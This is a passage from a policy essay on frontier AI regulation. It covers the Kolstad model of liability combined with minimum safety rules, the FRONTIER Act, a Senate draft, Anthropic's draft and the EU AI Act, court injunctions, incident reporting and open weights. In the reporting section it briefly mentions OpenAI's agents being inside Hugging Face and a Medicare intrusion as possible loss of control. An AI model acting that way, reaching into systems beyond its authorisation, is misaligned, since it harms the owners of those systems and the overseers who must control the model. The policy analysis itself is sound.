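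Part of the trouble is that analysts cannot list everything that might go wrong, let alone say how likely it is. *Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes that one group write detailed stories of possible catastrophes and that insurance underwriters then estimate the probability and cost of each. This would make people state their guesses as numbers that others could dispute, though the paper does not claim it would remove the uncertainty.

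Another approach is to limit what a model can do or help someone do in areas such as cyberattacks and biological threats. Testers can partly measure a model's abilities, whereas nobody can observe a 0.04 percent chance of disaster. Whoever sets the limit still has to guess how often an ability would lead to harm. Tse and colleagues want testing to trigger extra precautions earlier for open-weight models than for closed ones, because the developer cannot restrict or monitor an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

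## Can approval and liability be combined?

Most dangerous industries face both kinds of control. An American drug company needs approval to sell a new medicine, and patients can still sue it if the medicine injures them. Yet economists long treated safety rules and liability as alternatives, and mostly asked which was cheaper to run. Shavell gave one reason to use both: some firms cannot pay for the harm they cause. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, gave another, which applies even to a developer that can pay every claim. If a developer doesn't know how much care a court will demand, a minimum safety rule can make liability work better.

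### Why unclear law leads to the wrong amount of care

An earlier version, by Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), sets out the model. Under negligence, a firm pays only if a court later decides that it took too little care. Suppose that a level of care *x* costs *C(x)* and leaves an expected harm of *A(x)*, and that a court will find that level inadequate with probability *R(x)*. The best level of care for society minimises *C(x)* + *A(x)*, but the firm minimises *C(x)* + *R(x)A(x)*.

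Extra care saves a firm money by reducing the harm it might have to pay for and by making it more likely to win in court. The firm counts only part of the reduction in harm, since it may win and pay nothing, while a better chance of winning only moves the loss onto the victim. If the law is very unclear, a little more care hardly improves the firm's chances, so the firm takes too little care. If the law is almost clear, slightly more care than the court will probably demand makes winning nearly certain, so the firm takes too much.

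Suppose a developer can spend $10 million, $20 million or $30 million on precautions. It thinks there is a 75% chance that a court would demand nothing and a 25% chance that the court would demand $80 million. On average, it expects the court to demand $20 million, which is the right amount.

| Spending on precautions | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Developer's expected cost, liability alone | Developer's expected cost, with a $10 million minimum |
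|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $60 million | $70 million | $25 million | $70 million |
| $20 million | $45 million | $65 million | $31.25 million | $65 million |
| $30 million | $40 million | $70 million | $40 million | $70 million |

Under liability alone, the developer spends $10 million because it expects to pay for the harm only one time in four. If a regulator then requires at least $10 million, the developer already complies. But in the model, no court will now accept less than the rule requires, which leaves only the strict court. Satisfying that court would cost $80 million, more than paying for the harm, so the developer expects to pay for any harm it causes and spends $20 million.

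Because the rule pushes firms above the minimum, Kolstad and colleagues conclude that the minimum should usually be lower than the ideal amount of care. They also find that a rule makes things worse if firms are already taking too much care.

The working paper acknowledges that the result depends heavily on how the rule changes what the developer expects from courts. If the lenient court adopted the $10 million minimum as its own standard, the developer would still have only one chance in four of losing, and would spend no more than before. A law that made compliance a complete defence would have the same drawback. The proof also has a smaller gap, which Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) try to fill in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* by adding one mild assumption.

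The working paper uses genetic engineering, which was then new, as its example of unclear law, and car accidents as its example of clear law. Frontier AI is more like genetic engineering, since developers have few settled standards of care. That may change for some harms. If courts decided exactly what a chatbot must do when a user mentions suicide, developers would probably do more than the courts required, and adding a minimum rule could make them even more cautious.

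*The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. Damages never fully compensate for a death, so negligence liability alone can give the wrong incentives, and the paper finds that the best policy may combine it with regulation. Neither argument requires an official to approve each product, since a government can require every car to have brakes without inspecting each one before it is sold.

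### Three American proposals and a European law

Three American proposals and the European Union's AI Act try to combine rules and liability in roughly this way. All four leave developers free to release a model without permission, as printers were after 1695, but give somebody the power to stop it.

The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Large developers would have to register, publish their safety procedures and pay for a yearly audit. Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a licensed outside organisation to judge whether their precautions were adequate. The Commerce Secretary could suspend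 or restrict a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", including one the developer used only internally.

The Senate draft is much vaguer. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, cites a Reuters report that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The bill would also let the government block the release of some unsafe models. The senators had published no text by mid-September and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

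Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, to suspend a model the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend one. Independent evaluators who found an imminent risk would have to report it to the department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

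The European Union already has such powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, and ask its provider to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These are formally requests, but a provider that ignores one can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

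| | FRONTIER Act | Senate draft | Anthropic's draft | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Release allowed; large developers must register | Release apparently allowed unless blocked | Release allowed, with duties to test and disclose | Release allowed, with duties to document and, for the most capable models, to test |
| Trigger for stopping a model | Imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from listed causes | Model judged unsafe; no published definition | Imminent risk above the same thresholds, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading control | Commission thinks it "necessary and appropriate" |
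| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | The government; agency not reported | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | European Commission |
| Burden of proof | On the Secretary, at a hearing in his own department | Not reported | Apparently on Commerce | Commission must give reasons; provider must document compliance |
| Appeal | Federal court in Washington, only after a final order | Federal court | Details not reported | EU courts |
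| Effect on lawsuits | Ordinary claims survive; licensed assessors almost immune | New duty of care; unclear whether victims could sue | Not reported | Claims depend mainly on national law and the product liability directive |

The FRONTIER Act would fit the theory of Kolstad and colleagues fairly well. It does not make compliance a defence, so a victim could still argue that a developer should have done more. Outside assessors would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. A very useful model could pass that test even if its developer had skipped a cheap precaution, but a court could still find the developer negligent. The assessors' test is therefore probably less strict than the ideal standard, as the theory recommends.

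Victims of a catastrophe could sue an outside assessor only for deaths or serious injuries caused by its wilful misconduct. An assessor could lose its licence for approving dangerously weak precautions, but unlike an insurer it would not have to pay for the disaster. This protection may attract firms to a new and risky trade, but it removes one of liability's main advantages.

A duty of care like the Senate's could fill a different gap by making companies pay for harm from agents they never sell. The libertarian Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* points out that existing law probably does not deal well with such harm. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* cites a Politico report that the Senate drafts would make companies legally responsible for reducing their models' harms. That could mean damages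 for victims or only penalties from a regulator.

### After the midterm elections

None of the American proposals is law. The Democrats won both houses in November 2026, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives them at least 259 seats in the House. But they would need 290 votes there to override a veto by President Trump if every member voted. Cato expects only narrow legislation to survive.

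The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on the day its sponsors introduced it (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). It had 11 co-sponsors by 18 November (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). If Congress does not pass it by early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Trahan is already rewriting it, and may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. The July version would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) cites California's and New York's safety laws as examples of what this clause targeted. Her outline of 19 November would override only weaker state laws, but she had not released the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA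 Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

### Court orders before the harm

People who fear a disaster can already ask a court for an order to prevent it, known as a *quia timet* ("because he fears") injunction. In the English case of *Fletcher v. Bealey* (1885), a paper manufacturer feared that chemical waste heaped beside a river would eventually poison the water he used. The judge refused the injunction because the manufacturer had not proved that the danger was imminent, but left him free to sue again if it became so.

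American courts are also demanding. A claimant must first show that the threatened injury would affect him in particular, and that it is nearly certain or that there is at least a substantial risk of it. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), environmental groups wanted to limit the Navy's use of sonar because it might injure whales. The U.S. Supreme Court held that anyone who wants an order before trial must show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible.

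Court orders to prevent harm are poorly suited to catastrophes. A claimant can argue that the harm would be irreversible, which helps because a court will not make such an order if money would be an adequate remedy. But the claimant must show that the harm is likely, and a 0.1 percent chance of disaster is not likely, however large the disaster. He would also need test results that only the developer has. And the court may make him promise security for the developer's losses in case the order turns out to be wrong, which he might be unable to afford if the order stopped a popular model for a month.

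Legislation can remove some of these obstacles. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would go to court for the public, so nobody would have to show that he was personally in danger. The U.S. House bill goes further and lets the Secretary issue the order himself. If a developer disobeyed, the Attorney General could get an injunction without proving irreparable harm. Private claimants would not get this help. A member of the public could send Commerce a confidential report about a dangerous incident, but officials would not have to read it.

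### How officials would find out in time

A power to suspend a model is of little use without duties to test, disclose and report. A press licenser could ask to see every book before it appeared, but an official who can only suspend a model needs some other way to learn that it is dangerous.

The FRONTIER Act imposes many such duties. A developer must publish a report on each new frontier model, including its assessments of catastrophic risk, by the time it releases the model. Large developers must send Commerce a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. The outside assessor of a very large developer must report at least every six months and alert the Secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the AI Act, regulators can learn that a model exists earlier. A provider must generally tell the Commission within two weeks of learning that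 a model will pass 10²⁵ operations, and it may learn this before training is finished.

Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would also have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident". According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, most of the events on the bill's list, including loss of control of a model and unauthorised access to its weights, need not involve any harm, but the government can act only on large dangers. This division seems sensible because small incidents are useful warnings and a report is far less of a burden on a developer than a suspension.

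The break-ins of 2026 show where the reporting duty might fail. The bill does not define "loss of control", but if the Medicare intrusion counted as one, a 72-hour limit would have got the news to Commerce weeks before OpenAI told the Australian government. The 72 hours start only when the developer has learned enough to believe that an incident has happened, so the duty would not have helped in the days before OpenAI realised that its agents were inside Hugging Face.

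The AI Kill Switch Act, another House bill, has a bigger gap. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. But it covers only systems offered to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, so it probably would not have applied to that attack.

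The FRONTIER Act's size limits could also become a problem, because officials could raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations by regulation but could not lower it. If better methods let a company build a dangerous model with less computing power than that, Congress would have to change the law before the company had to report the model to Commerce.

### Open weights

A suspension order cannot reach copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The FRONTIER Act tries to address this by extending an order to modified versions of a suspended model and to later models trained largely on its outputs. But the order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them, so anyone else who had downloaded the weights could go on using them. The European Commission's power to request a recall has much the same weakness, since the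 provider has no way to recall downloaded copies.

The bill treats releasing a model's weights as a change that requires a new assessment and report, but the developer can publish the report with the weights, which gives officials no time to read it before the release. Requiring the report 60 days earlier, much as the drug law of 1938 did for new medicines, would give them that time. Developers of open-weight models would then face something close to pre-release approval, while developers of closed models could still release them at once. The difference is justified if officials have a real chance of finding a danger in those 60 days and equally dangerous weights are not already available elsewhere.

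### When an emergency power becomes a licence

Any strong power to suspend products can become a power to license them in practice, because a company that could lose its main product overnight will want to ask officials before release whether they object. OpenAI's restricted release of GPT-5.6 suggests this.

Cato fears that a government with broad discretion would use that discretion against companies whose models produce content officials dislike. It wants the government to prove its case under clear criteria and get a judge's approval before every shutdown. Anthropic's draft comes closest to this. Anthropic has an interest in making suspension harder, but it has also experienced what happens when a department can act alone.

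The FRONTIER Act has real protections. The Secretary would have to state the reasons for each order and the conditions for lifting it, send Congress a copy within three days, and publish final orders, with redactions if necessary. No other official, including the President, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This limit would make it harder to repeat the directive of June 2026, though an official might still try by citing a different danger.

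The protections are weakest at the start. The Secretary could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days before making a full finding, and in an urgent case could do so without warning the developer. The developer could ask for a hearing within the department, but apart from some constitutional claims it could not go to court until the Secretary made the order final. The June directive lasted 18 days, so a similar order under the bill could begin and end without any judge considering whether the evidence supported it. Final orders would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew them without limit if he made a new finding each time.

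The trigger is also looser than it sounds, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. A present risk qualifies even if the disaster itself is far off, so a Secretary could argue that any model with a foreseeable and material chance of causing a catastrophe already meets the definition. An order could also apply to particular people or depend on particular safeguards, so officials could again decide which customers a developer may serve.

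Requiring a judge's approval first would address most of this, but Cato accepts that such safeguards could slow the response to an emergency. Under American surveillance law, the Attorney General can authorise emergency surveillance of a suspected foreign agent without a court order, but has to apply for one within seven days. Congress could adopt a similar compromise by letting the Secretary suspend a model at once, with the suspension ending after a week unless a judge extended it. Developers would probably still consult officials before a release, but a developer that refused an informal request would risk one week offline before a judge heard the case, instead of more than six weeks.
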